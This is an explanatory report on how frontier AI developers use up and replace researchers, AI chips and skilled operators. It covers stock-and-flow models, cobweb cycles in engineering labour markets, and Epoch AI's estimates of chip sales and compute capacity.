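# Depletion and replenishment of scarce inputs to frontier AI: researchers, chips and skilled operators

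## What it means to use up researchers, chips and operators

Frontier AI development means designing, training and testing the most capable AI models. Few companies do it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, covers five of them in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). All five need trained researchers, AI chips and skilled operators, meaning the electricians, technicians and engineers who build, run and repair chip plants, data centres and computing clusters.

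Unlike oil, researchers, chips and skilled operators can be replenished. Universities graduate new researchers, factories make new chips, and apprentices become electricians. Saying that frontier developers are using up these inputs therefore means that loss and demand are outpacing replacement.

Researchers choose a model's design and training data, test ideas in small experiments, write the code for the large training run and look for faults in the resulting model. AI chips, also called accelerators, do the arithmetic. The main types are GPUs, most of them from Nvidia, and TPUs, which Google designs. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The same chips also run finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity, or compute, roughly evenly between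 research and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Operators keep a chip plant's machines working, wire and cool the data centre, and replace parts when a cluster breaks down. CSET's *Workforce* points out that chip plants cannot run at scale without a steady supply of such specialised workers.

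Researchers, chips and operators can partly replace one another. A developer with plenty of chips can test many ideas, while one with few chips may need better researchers to choose which ideas to test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another without reducing output.

### Stocks, flows and delays

Suppose a town has 100 doctors in January. Over the year, eight newly qualified doctors arrive and five leave practice, so by December there are 103. The number of doctors at a given moment is a stock, and the numbers that arrive and leave over a given period are flows. The retirement rate is the share of the stock that leaves each year, here 5 per cent. In this sense, a chip retires when it breaks or when newer chips make it too costly to run, and a researcher retires, at any age, by leaving for a different kind of work.

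If five doctors arrive and eight leave, a town that started the year with 100 ends it with 97. This is depletion, because losses exceeded additions. Scarcity means that demand exceeds the available stock at the going price, which can happen even while the stock is growing. If the town's population has grown or aged, patients may wait longer for one of 103 doctors than they used to wait for one of 100. A town can also lose doctors without having a shortage if its residents are leaving faster.

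A council that notices the queue cannot clear it by spring, because medical training takes years. The time between deciding to produce more of an input and having it ready for use is the pipeline delay. It explains how a shortage can persist when everybody sees it and many would pay to end it. It also explains some gluts, as the people who began training during the shortage may qualify after it has passed. (Modellers write all this as equations, in which next year's stock is this year's plus additions minus losses.)

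Adding AI chips means building the factory, making the chips and then installing them, and the delays from each step add up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that installation at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI compute, took about three months as of May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Developers have to commit much earlier. Anthropic describes buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which means guessing at demand for products that may not exist yet.

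### Removed, moved or occupied

People say that AI companies "consume" talent and chips, and the word covers three quite different events.

A chip leaves the world's stock when it fails or becomes too outdated to be useful, and only new production makes up for the loss. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at between three and six years. For simplicity, its dataset counts chips sold without subtracting those that have since failed or been retired, so a running total of sales overstates the working stock, and does so more as the early chips age.

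When one developer hires a researcher from another, the world's supply of AI researchers does not change. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta's new laboratory. Each researcher who accepted was a loss to their previous employer, perhaps a serious one if they left with undocumented knowledge of an unfinished project.

A tenant occupies a data centre for a time, and the owner can later let it to someone else. The clearest case is Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reported that SpaceX leased all of it to Anthropic, a direct rival, in May 2026, having moved its own model training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The companies have since enlarged and amended the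 deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on both companies' filings, reports that the October terms let either side leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. In June, SpaceX had told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left.

The longer a lease runs, the closer occupation comes to removal. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic leases TPUs from the chip company Broadcom for five years and cannot end the leases early unless there is a default. If TPUs last about as long as Nvidia's chips, the leases will cover most or all of their useful life, and the chips may be of little use to anyone else afterwards. A lease with a 90-day exit also counts as renting, but it leaves other developers a much better prospect of using the same hardware.

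Hours of use behave differently again. A chip that runs overnight can still be used the next day, but that night's capacity is gone whether or not anyone used it. Nobody can save unused compute from a quiet month to meet a rush in the next.

### One firm's shortage in a growing world supply

Anthropic told investors that it has consistently faced conditions where "customer demand exceeds available compute". The world's stock of AI chips grew throughout that time, but a developer can use only the chips it owns or has contracted for, and it signed those contracts a year or more earlier.

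A company selling shares has an interest in saying that demand exceeds what it can supply, so the statement needs other evidence to support it. Anthropic's usage limits provide some. Before the Colossus deal, Anthropic limited how much even paying customers could use its Claude models. On the day it announced the deal, it doubled the limits on its coding product for paid plans and dropped peak-hour caps for some subscribers. This suggests that a lack of capacity, rather than caution or pricing strategy, had been holding the company back.

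Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest likely served smaller developers, openly downloadable models, and systems that have little to do with the frontier, such as those that select posts for social media feeds. While others hold a large share, frontier developers can expand faster than world production by outbidding them. Once frontier developers hold most of the stock, they can grow only about as fast as factories and data-centre builders allow.

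The outbidding raises prices for everyone. GPU rental prices rose in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the likeliest cause. In the same letter to the regulator, SpaceX wrote of a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", but it had a motive to say so because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. The rise in prices is better evidence that compute was scarce even as the stock of chips grew.

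### A common unit for chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a plain count of them means little. Their capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. You et al. calculate this from a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) per second. Google's old TPU v3 peaks at 123 trillion of these operations per second, or about 0.06 H100-equivalents, so it takes about sixteen of them to match one H100. It takes about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to do the same.

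Whether a stock looks depleted depends on the unit used to measure it. If a data centre scraps sixteen TPU v3s and installs one H100, it has fifteen fewer chips and the same compute. A stock can therefore shrink in number while its capacity holds steady or grows.

Peak speed is also a manufacturer's specification, and real performance varies with the task. The H200, a later version of the H100, has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked beside the processor) to the H100's 80, but a unit that measures only arithmetic doesn't count the extra memory. The difference between arithmetic speed and real performance can be large even in worldwide totals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown considerably faster than its 8-bit compute. The same number of H100-equivalents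 can also be more useful for some purposes than for others. Colossus 1 contains several types of GPU, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* suggests that this mixture made it poorly suited to training models and may be a key reason SpaceX let it go. The unit is therefore better for tracking the world's stock over time than for judging whether a particular developer has the chips it needs.

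### Who counts as a researcher or an operator

For people, the first difficulty is deciding whom to count. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues that the usual measures of the "AI workforce" combine three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who adopt AI tools in other jobs, and workers whose tasks are exposed to change from AI. An accountant who uses a chatbot belongs to the second group, and training more accountants would not relieve a shortage of people who can train models.

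Some of the blurring comes from method. One common approach counts everyone in certain occupations, including the many who never touch AI development. Another counts any job advertisement that lists an AI skill, even in passing. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, apply CSET's narrower definition instead. An AI development job requires specialised knowledge, skills and abilities, and it contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. Experts labelled 1,023 job advertisements by hand with the help of this grid:

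| Does the role contribute directly to technical development? | AI skills required | AI skills perhaps required | AI skills not required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Included | Included | Included |
| Maybe | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| No | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The grid is looser than the definition because its top row includes people whose jobs need no AI skills, provided they contribute directly. For example, it includes a project manager on a team that builds AI but not a cloud database administrator, who supports computing in general.

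The researchers then trained a classifier on a larger set of advertisements and ran it over US postings going back to 2010. Job titles were a poor guide, since 94 per cent of advertisements for machine learning engineers were for AI development, but only 52 per cent of those for data scientists were. To estimate the number of workers, the researchers assumed that AI development jobs make up the same share of each occupation among current employees as among postings. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles. They estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States held AI development jobs in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million under CSET's earlier and broader definition.

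Even the smaller number includes far more people than frontier researchers, since it counts people who build AI applications for any employer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and only some of them are researchers. A narrow definition of a frontier researcher covers the people who design, train and test models at a frontier developer, and a broad one covers everyone with the skills to be hired for that work. CSET's builders are a rough and probably generous upper bound on the broad group in the United States.

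Whether a hire adds to the stock depends on which stock is counted. When an engineer leaves a bank to join Anthropic, the narrow stock grows by one and the broad stock stays the same. A new graduate who takes the same job may add to both. Frontier developers can therefore hire rapidly for years without any increase in the number of people able to do the work.

Operators raise the same problem. Defined narrowly, they are people with experience of chip plants, AI data centres or large computing clusters. Defined broadly, they include any electrician or technician who could learn the job in reasonable time. Under the broad definition, an electrician who moves from hospitals to data centres adds nothing to the total supply, and the hospitals lose a worker. CSET's count excludes most operators, but the boundary is unclear. CSET treats the engineering needed to scale up a model as development,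 so an engineer who keeps a large training run going may well count as a builder of AI, while the electrician who wired the data centre does not.

### Two questions for every input

Whether the stock is growing faster than demand has to be inferred from signs of unmet demand, such as rising prices and wages, long-unfilled vacancies, waiting times for delivery, and limits on what paying customers may do. Counting what developers use cannot settle the question, because they cannot use more chips or employ more researchers than exist. The answer also depends on whose demand is measured, since a supply that keeps pace with demand across the whole economy may still fall behind demand from frontier developers.

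Using researchers, chips and skilled operators today could either reduce or increase their future supply, whereas burning a barrel of oil leaves less for later. Money spent on chips now helps pay for the factories that will make later ones. Junior researchers learn by working beside senior ones, so employing people can increase the supply of skilled researchers, but a developer that hires a professor away from a university may also take a teacher from the next generation of students. On a building site, an experienced electrician who spends the day showing an apprentice how to wire a power cabinet finishes fewer cabinets but helps train a future electrician.

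## How stocks that are used and replaced are modelled

The same equation describes any stock that people use and replace, whether of chips, researchers or electricians. Next year's stock equals this year's stock, less retirements, plus the additions that producers started one pipeline delay ago. In symbols:

S(t+1) = S(t) − r × S(t) + A(t−d)

Here S(t) is the stock in year t, r is the retirement rate, d is the pipeline delay in years, and A(t−d) is the quantity that producers started d years earlier. (Models of a mine drop the last term, and models of a fishery make it depend on how many fish are left.)

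The stock, S(t), grows whenever arrivals, A(t−d), exceed retirements, r × S(t). Its growth rate is A(t−d)/S(t) − r. For example, if 20 per cent of a stock of 100 chips retire in a year and 120 new chips arrive, the stock doubles to 200.

A stock can double and still fall short of demand. If the supply of chips grows from 100 to 200 in a year, while the number buyers want at the same price grows from 100 to 300, buyers end the year 100 chips short. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*, report that the economists Blank and Stigler defined a labour shortage in much this way in 1957, as a situation in which the number of workers employers want at recent rates of pay grows faster than the number available.

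To meet all the demand, factories would have had to deliver 220 chips instead of 120. With a two-year delay, they would have had to start all 220 two years earlier. If demand had been tripling every year, buyers would have wanted only about 11 chips at that time, and few manufacturers would have started twenty times as many.

A stock can grow even when production is constant. If 120 chips arrive every year and a fifth of the stock retires, the stock rises until it reaches 600, when 120 chips also retire every year. In general, it levels off at A/r, the number arriving each year divided by the fraction that retires. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that a flat budget for AI hardware could still enlarge the stock of compute for years.

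A fixed retirement rate is a simplification that works badly for a young stock. If every chip lasts exactly five years and the stock has tripled annually, the chips that retire this year were bought when there were very few, so they make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Heavy losses come later, when the large recent purchases reach five years old.

### How long one user can outgrow the stock

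How long a developer can keep outbidding other users for chips depends on its share of the stock, s, and on how fast that share grows. Each year its own use multiplies by some factor and the stock multiplies by a smaller one, and g is the first factor divided by the second. After one year the share is s × g, and after t years it is s × g^t. The developer has absorbed everything when that product reaches 1, which gives

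t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 1 or less, the developer never gets there.

In May 2026 Epoch AI offered what it called a naive illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. The value of g is then 4/3. With a starting stock of 100 units, the figures run as follows:

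| Year | Two developers | World stock | Developers' share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 220 |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 580 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 1,420 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 2,980 |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 3,820 |

Epoch AI rounds the fifth-year share to 80 per cent. By the formula, the two developers would absorb the whole stock in ln(5)/ln(4/3), or about 5.6 years.

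The last column shows everyone else's compute growing almost fiftyfold in five years, so for most of the period nobody needs to give any up. Their compute peaks shortly before the end of year five, then falls to zero in about ten months. Growth in other users' compute is therefore poor evidence that much headroom remains.

How long the two developers would take to use the world's entire stock depends much more on the growth rates than on their starting share. Epoch AI put their actual share at the end of 2025 at 15 to 20 per cent, and starting from 15 per cent adds only a year. If the world's stock doubled each year, which Epoch AI treats as the low end of what current spending growth would buy, the two would be using all of it in 2.3 years. If the stock tripled each year and their own use grew 3.3-fold, they would need about 17 years.

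Much of the remaining compute is also committed under long contracts, as Epoch AI acknowledges, although a developer can sometimes buy out the current user. Epoch AI reckons that continuing to quadruple once the headroom has gone would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. It thinks spending could grow that fast from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

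### Why delays cause overshoot

Suppose a chip plant is short of ten technicians and training takes three years. Each January the manager counts the unfilled posts and takes on that many trainees. The first ten are still training in the second and third Januaries, so the manager counts ten vacancies and takes on ten more each time. In the fourth January the first ten qualify and fill the posts. The manager stops recruiting, but the other twenty trainees will have no posts to fill when they qualify.

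A five-year course would have produced forty surplus trainees. The manager could have avoided the problem by counting trainees as well as vacancies. That is easy inside one plant, but much harder when thousands of students or dozens of companies decide separately and cannot see one another's plans.

Factories can end up too large even when everybody counts correctly. If a fifth of chips retire each year, factories must make 220 to take a stock of 100 chips to 300 in a year. If buyers then want to stay at 300, factories need to make only 60 a year, and almost three-quarters of their capacity is idle. If they keep making 220 a year, the stock grows towards 1,100. An industry that supplies a fast-growing stock is exposed to any slowdown in that growth, even if buyers want a larger stock than ever before.

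### Shortages that outlast rising pay

*The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) reports that Americans worried about a shortage of engineers for decades after the Second World War, most of all after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. This puzzled economists, who expected employers that couldn't find engineers to offer more money until they could.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, explained how a shortage can last while pay rises. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, lists their three causes of such a "dynamic shortage": demand that rises quickly and persistently, a supply that responds little to pay, and a market that reacts slowly. The market reacts slowly because an employer has to notice that the current salary no longer attracts people, then decide how much more to offer and for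 how many posts, and engineers elsewhere have to hear of the offer and act on it. Employers may also hold back because a higher salary for newcomers can oblige them to pay existing staff more.

A companion paper, *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958), gives the mathematics. In its equations, pay rises at a rate proportional to the number of unfilled posts. Suppose that demand for a single profession grows by 100 posts a year at any given salary. Each extra $1,000 of pay removes 50 vacancies, because some people join the profession and some employers decide to do without. Employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for every 100 vacancies.

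Vacancies then build up towards 200. At that level pay rises by $2,000 a year, which removes 100 vacancies a year, as many as growing demand adds. The shortage lasts as long as demand keeps growing at that pace, and pay stays below the level that would end it. If employers reacted twice as fast, vacancies would settle at 100, but pay would still rise by $2,000 a year. The same pay growth can therefore occur with a large shortage or a small one, and telling which requires counting vacancies as well.

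It is less clear whether the engineers of the 1950s were such a case. Kuehn and Salzman note that economists at the time found little sign of a classic shortage in data on wages, employment and graduates. Barnow and colleagues recount that Arrow and Capron themselves suspected many people who complained of a shortage really meant that demand for engineers ought to be higher than it was.

### Cobwebs, and students who look ahead

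In Arrow's equations supply responds to pay immediately, but an engineering degree takes about four years. Freeman made that delay central to his explanation in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* describes the resulting cycle, starting from a sudden rise in demand, such as when NASA was founded in 1958. New engineers can't be trained immediately, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay draws more students into engineering. Four years later they graduate together, employers will hire them all only at lower pay, and people start to complain of a glut. Enrolment falls, and four years after that engineers are scarce again. On a graph of pay against the number of engineers, these changes trace a cobweb shape around the point where supply and demand balance.

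Farmers call this pattern the hog cycle, in which high pork prices lead them all to breed pigs at once. Engel and Hamann (2016), in *The Hog Cycle of Law Professors*, explain when the swings die out. If employers' hiring responds to pay more strongly than enrolment does, each swing is smaller than the last. Pay that starts 20 per cent above its long-run level might fall to 10 per cent below it when the extra students graduate, then rise to 5 per cent above it. If enrolment responds more strongly than hiring, the swings grow.

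Engel and Hamann looked for a hog cycle among German legal scholars, who need about eight years after their doctorate to qualify for a professorship. The state fixes professors' salaries, so the number of open posts, rather than pay, signals demand to young scholars. In records from 1960 to 2009, years in which many people qualified tended to be followed nine years later by years in which few did. About four extra qualifications in one year were associated with one fewer nine years later. This fits the direction of a hog cycle, but in this simple version of the analysis the link was only borderline significant and accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation.

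Freeman's paper covered the US engineering market from 1948 to 1972. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated his analysis and extended it to 1986, and its model fit enrolment closely. The close fit shows that enrolment responds to the job market, but it is weaker evidence that students consider only current conditions when they choose.

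Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, argued that students look further ahead. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* sets out an earlier version of their model, which has four equations. One is the stock equation, with new graduates as the additions. Another makes pay depend on the number of engineers and on demand for their work. The other two make enrolment depend on the earnings students expect over a career in engineering, compared with what other careers offer. A student who sees crowded engineering classes can work out that many others will graduate around the same time and may choose another field, which makes the next glut smaller.

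Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment was highly sensitive to career prospects and that a model with forward-looking students fitted the US data reasonably well. They concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than the people in it. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, a study of Canadian scientists and engineers, also found support for Ryoo and Rosen's model.

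People starting a doctorate have to predict the job market further ahead, which is harder. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, studied what happened when Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US academic research in medicine, between 1998 and 2004. Pay for biomedical scientists rose and more students enrolled. Their doctorates often took six years or more, so many of them reached the job market just as the funding stopped growing. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate that enrolment rose by about 3.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in current relative pay, so these students seem to have behaved more like Freeman's than Ryoo and Rosen's. The estimate could be quite inaccurate, because it rests on only twelve years of data, dominated by one large boom. An AI researcher's doctorate is more like a biomedical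 doctorate than a four-year engineering degree, so the risk of a badly timed wave of graduates is probably higher than in engineering.

### Chip orders

Companies that order chips face the same delay, but unlike students, they can order more than they need. When chips are scarce, customers hoard the ones they have and place duplicate orders with several suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Chipmakers are separated from final users by a long supply chain and can't easily see what those users need, so demand can look much larger to them than it is.

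Suppose three cloud companies need 1,000 chips each, and suppliers can deliver only half of what they order. Each company orders 2,000 in the hope of getting 1,000, so orders total 6,000 chips when the companies need only 3,000. If chipmakers build enough capacity for 6,000, deliveries speed up when it opens, and the cloud companies cancel half their orders because they no longer need to over-order. Students in a cobweb model respond to real salaries, but the chipmakers here respond to orders that the shortage has inflated.

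A chipmaker that has been through this may doubt a full order book and build less than customers ask for. If the demand is real, the shortage lasts longer. Contracts that buyers cannot cancel help with both problems, because a company that must pay for every chip has less reason to order twice, and the chipmaker has more reason to believe the order.

### Teachers as the source of new researchers

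Pay affects how many people want to train, but limited places at training institutions can slow the response to a shortage, as Veneri points out. In the biomedical case, enrolment followed the number of funded places even more closely than it followed pay. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each extra NIH-funded traineeship, fellowship or research assistantship brought in about one extra new student in the same year.

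A model of researchers therefore needs a second stock, the teachers, whose number determines how many new researchers can start. In an invented example, 100 university teachers each take on one new student and graduate one researcher every year, and training takes five years. AI companies hire 20 of the teachers as full-time researchers just before a new class begins. The other 80 see the departing teachers' existing students through to graduation but still take on only one new student each per year.

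| Years after hiring | New graduates that year | Researchers, compared with no hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +20 |
| 1 to 4 | 100 | +20 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | −20 |
| 7 | 80 | −40 |
| 8 | 80 | −60 |
| 10 | 80 | −100 |

The gain disappears in year five, when the first smaller class graduates. Total research stays ahead for longer because the 20 former teachers have by then put in 100 extra person-years of work. The growing shortfall cancels that lead during year eight.

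The year in which the gain disappears depends on the length of training and how many researchers each teacher produces per year, not on how many teachers are hired. Hiring 40 would double both the gain and the annual loss. If training takes d years and each teacher graduates f researchers per year, the gain disappears in year d − 1 + 1/f. With five years' training, teachers who graduate one researcher every two years would delay this only to year six, and those who graduate one every five years to year nine.

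The result is more sensitive to what happens to the existing students. If they leave when their supervisor does, the university loses 20 graduates in the first year and the gain is gone by then. The stock equation gives the long-run loss. If 5 per cent of researchers retire each year, 100 graduates a year can sustain a stock of 2,000, while 80 can sustain only 1,600.

Universities would presumably refill some of the posts. If they replace all 20 teachers with working researchers, teaching recovers but the immediate gain is lost, because 20 researchers have left to teach. Hiring from abroad would preserve both the teaching and the gain, but leave the places those recruits came from somewhat worse off. The companies might also offset part of the loss if the former teachers train junior colleagues at work. The shortfall disappears only if they train about as many people as they did at the university,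 and equally well.

### Quality, prices and substitutes

In the example, all 100 teachers are equally good, and so are their students. A company that can pay almost anything will probably recruit the most accomplished teachers, and losing those 20 could do more harm than losing 20 average ones. The harm could be smaller if those who leave mostly did research and supervised few students. Employers who face a shortage may also keep up their number of researchers by hiring less able scientists, which the National Academies warn could mean fewer breakthroughs, more mistakes and more supervision.

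The share formula leaves out prices, which affect the pace of absorption. A developer that keeps enlarging its share has to outbid users who value their compute more and more highly, so going from 84 per cent to all of it would probably be slower and more expensive than the formula implies, and may never finish. Higher pay can also attract people without any new training. The National Academies use "technical reserve" for people who could do technical work with reasonable retraining but currently do something else or have retired. That reserve may be large, since Kuehn and Salzman report that only 38 per cent of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013. Migration can also act quickly. The National Academies estimate that work visas can change the number of engineers in the United States within a year, which makes the cobweb's swings shorter and milder.

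Employers can also change who does the work. Veneri describes how American hospitals, short of registered nurses in the late 1980s, asked their nurses to work more overtime and gave some of their tasks to nursing aides and other staff. Easing one shortage this way can start another. Arrow observed in 1958 that an employer who found theoretical mathematicians too expensive could partly replace them with more computing, and would then need more electrical engineers. In his model, a rise in demand for one profession pushes up pay in related ones, including those for which demand has not grown. How far computing can replace researchers today depends on the production function, which relates a developer's inputs to its research output.

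## Sales records: how many chips exist and who uses them

The stock equation requires the number of chips added each year, but nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. Chip companies report their quarterly revenue to investors but seldom say how many chips they shipped. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from revenue.

### From revenue to chips

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI starts its calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller, with the company's revenue from data-centre computing hardware, which was about $102 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It divides this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price, based on press reports and analysts' estimates, to get the number of chips. Finally, it multiplies each count by the chip's peak speed relative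 to an H100 to get H100-equivalents.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 521,000 B200s, an early model of its Blackwell generation, in the first quarter of 2025. At about $37,000 each, they brought in about $19 billion. A B200's peak speed is about 2.5 times an H100's, so these sales came to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia also sold about 362,000 H20s that quarter, but the H20 is a much weaker model for the Chinese market, so these sales added only 54,000 H100-equivalents.

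Much of the error comes from the price. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so the revenue includes the rest of the server. The product mix can also be wrong. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. Its total was about 2 per cent too low in number of chips, but about 7 per cent too low in H100-equivalents because Blackwells are much faster.

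Counting Google's TPUs takes more guesswork, because Google buys them from Broadcom and neither company publishes a price or a count. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Its executives put custom processors at roughly 65 per cent of that, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a chip by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then adding a profit margin for Broadcom of about 60 per cent of the selling price. This gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPU v7 that costs about $5,000 to make. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same money would buy about 50 per cent more chips.

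Such estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first used satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports about Amazon's data centres to estimate that the company had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. The error was large for Amazon, but at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents it was only about 5 per cent of the world total at the time.

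Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent intervals for most chips, with the upper end about twice the lower. The world total is probably more reliable, because Nvidia makes up more than 60 per cent of it and Epoch AI can check Nvidia's sales best. The database leaves out some smaller makers, which Epoch AI believes account for less than a tenth of the world's compute.

### Yearly additions and the running total

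The compute that chip companies sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production after the release of ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 of that growth, since performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, and higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026.

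By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if it takes two. The lag matters this much because sales have grown so fast that the last quarter of 2025 accounted for about a fifth of the recorded total. The lag also varies: in early 2025, racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems overheated, and many sat unused in data centres for months after delivery.

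Press reports often fail to distinguish chips sold from working chips. When Epoch AI launched its database in January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* presented the running total of sales as existing computing capacity. (That total was lower than 20 million largely because figures for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete.) The confusion is worse with growth rates. Epoch AI stated on its own chart that month that "total available computing capacity" had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales.

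An invented series that follows the same pattern as real sales shows why the two rates differ:

| Year | Sold that year | Growth in sales | Total sold so far | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 10 | |
| 2 | 60 | 6× | 70 | 7× |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5× | 220 | 3.1× |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5× | 595 | 2.7× |
| 5 | 375 | 1× | 970 | 1.6× |

After sales growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than sales for some years. The actual figures look much like years 3 and 4. The world's total tripled in 2025 while additions grew 2.7-fold, and in the year to mid-2026 the total grew 2.6-fold. The earlier headroom calculation assumed tripling, which was out of date by mid-2026. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year instead, OpenAI and Anthropic would absorb the world's compute in about 3.7 years rather than 5.6.

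Chip companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so growth of 2.6-fold implies roughly 31 million a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second quarter. Their combined compute grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google had moved to more powerful versions. In Epoch AI's January data, TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2025 were also close to 800,000 chips, but they provided only 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If that estimate still holds, nearly all of the year's growth in TPU compute came from better chips rather than more of them.

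TPU production tends to switch abruptly from one model to another, so a doubling in one quarter is a poor guide to the next. Broadcom does expect more growth, however. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports a forecast of $21.7 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for the following quarter, more than Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for all of 2025. But the company now also supplies TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for Meta, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that it has begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. As the revenue comes from more customers, estimates of TPU numbers will probably become less certain.

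### Why capacity for agents grew faster

The Russian technology site iXBT published an article headlined *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip power grew 4.6-fold in a year"). According to the article, the 4.6 figure is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in capacity for running AI agents, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

An agent that repairs a large program may need to work with hundreds of pages of code and notes at once. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text for each new token (a word or part of a word), the system stores intermediate results and reads them back. Even a chip with fast arithmetic can then spend much of its time waiting for data. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, points out that long sessions fill the high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some stored results to slower memory and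 pass others between machines.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request in its test workload has about 262,000 tokens of stored text and 1,000 new ones. On this measure a GB300, Nvidia's later Blackwell system, has eight times the capacity of an H200, although its peak arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. Adding 60 GB300s to a data centre with 100 H200s would therefore raise its arithmetic capacity to about 2.5 times the original level and its agent capacity to almost six times.

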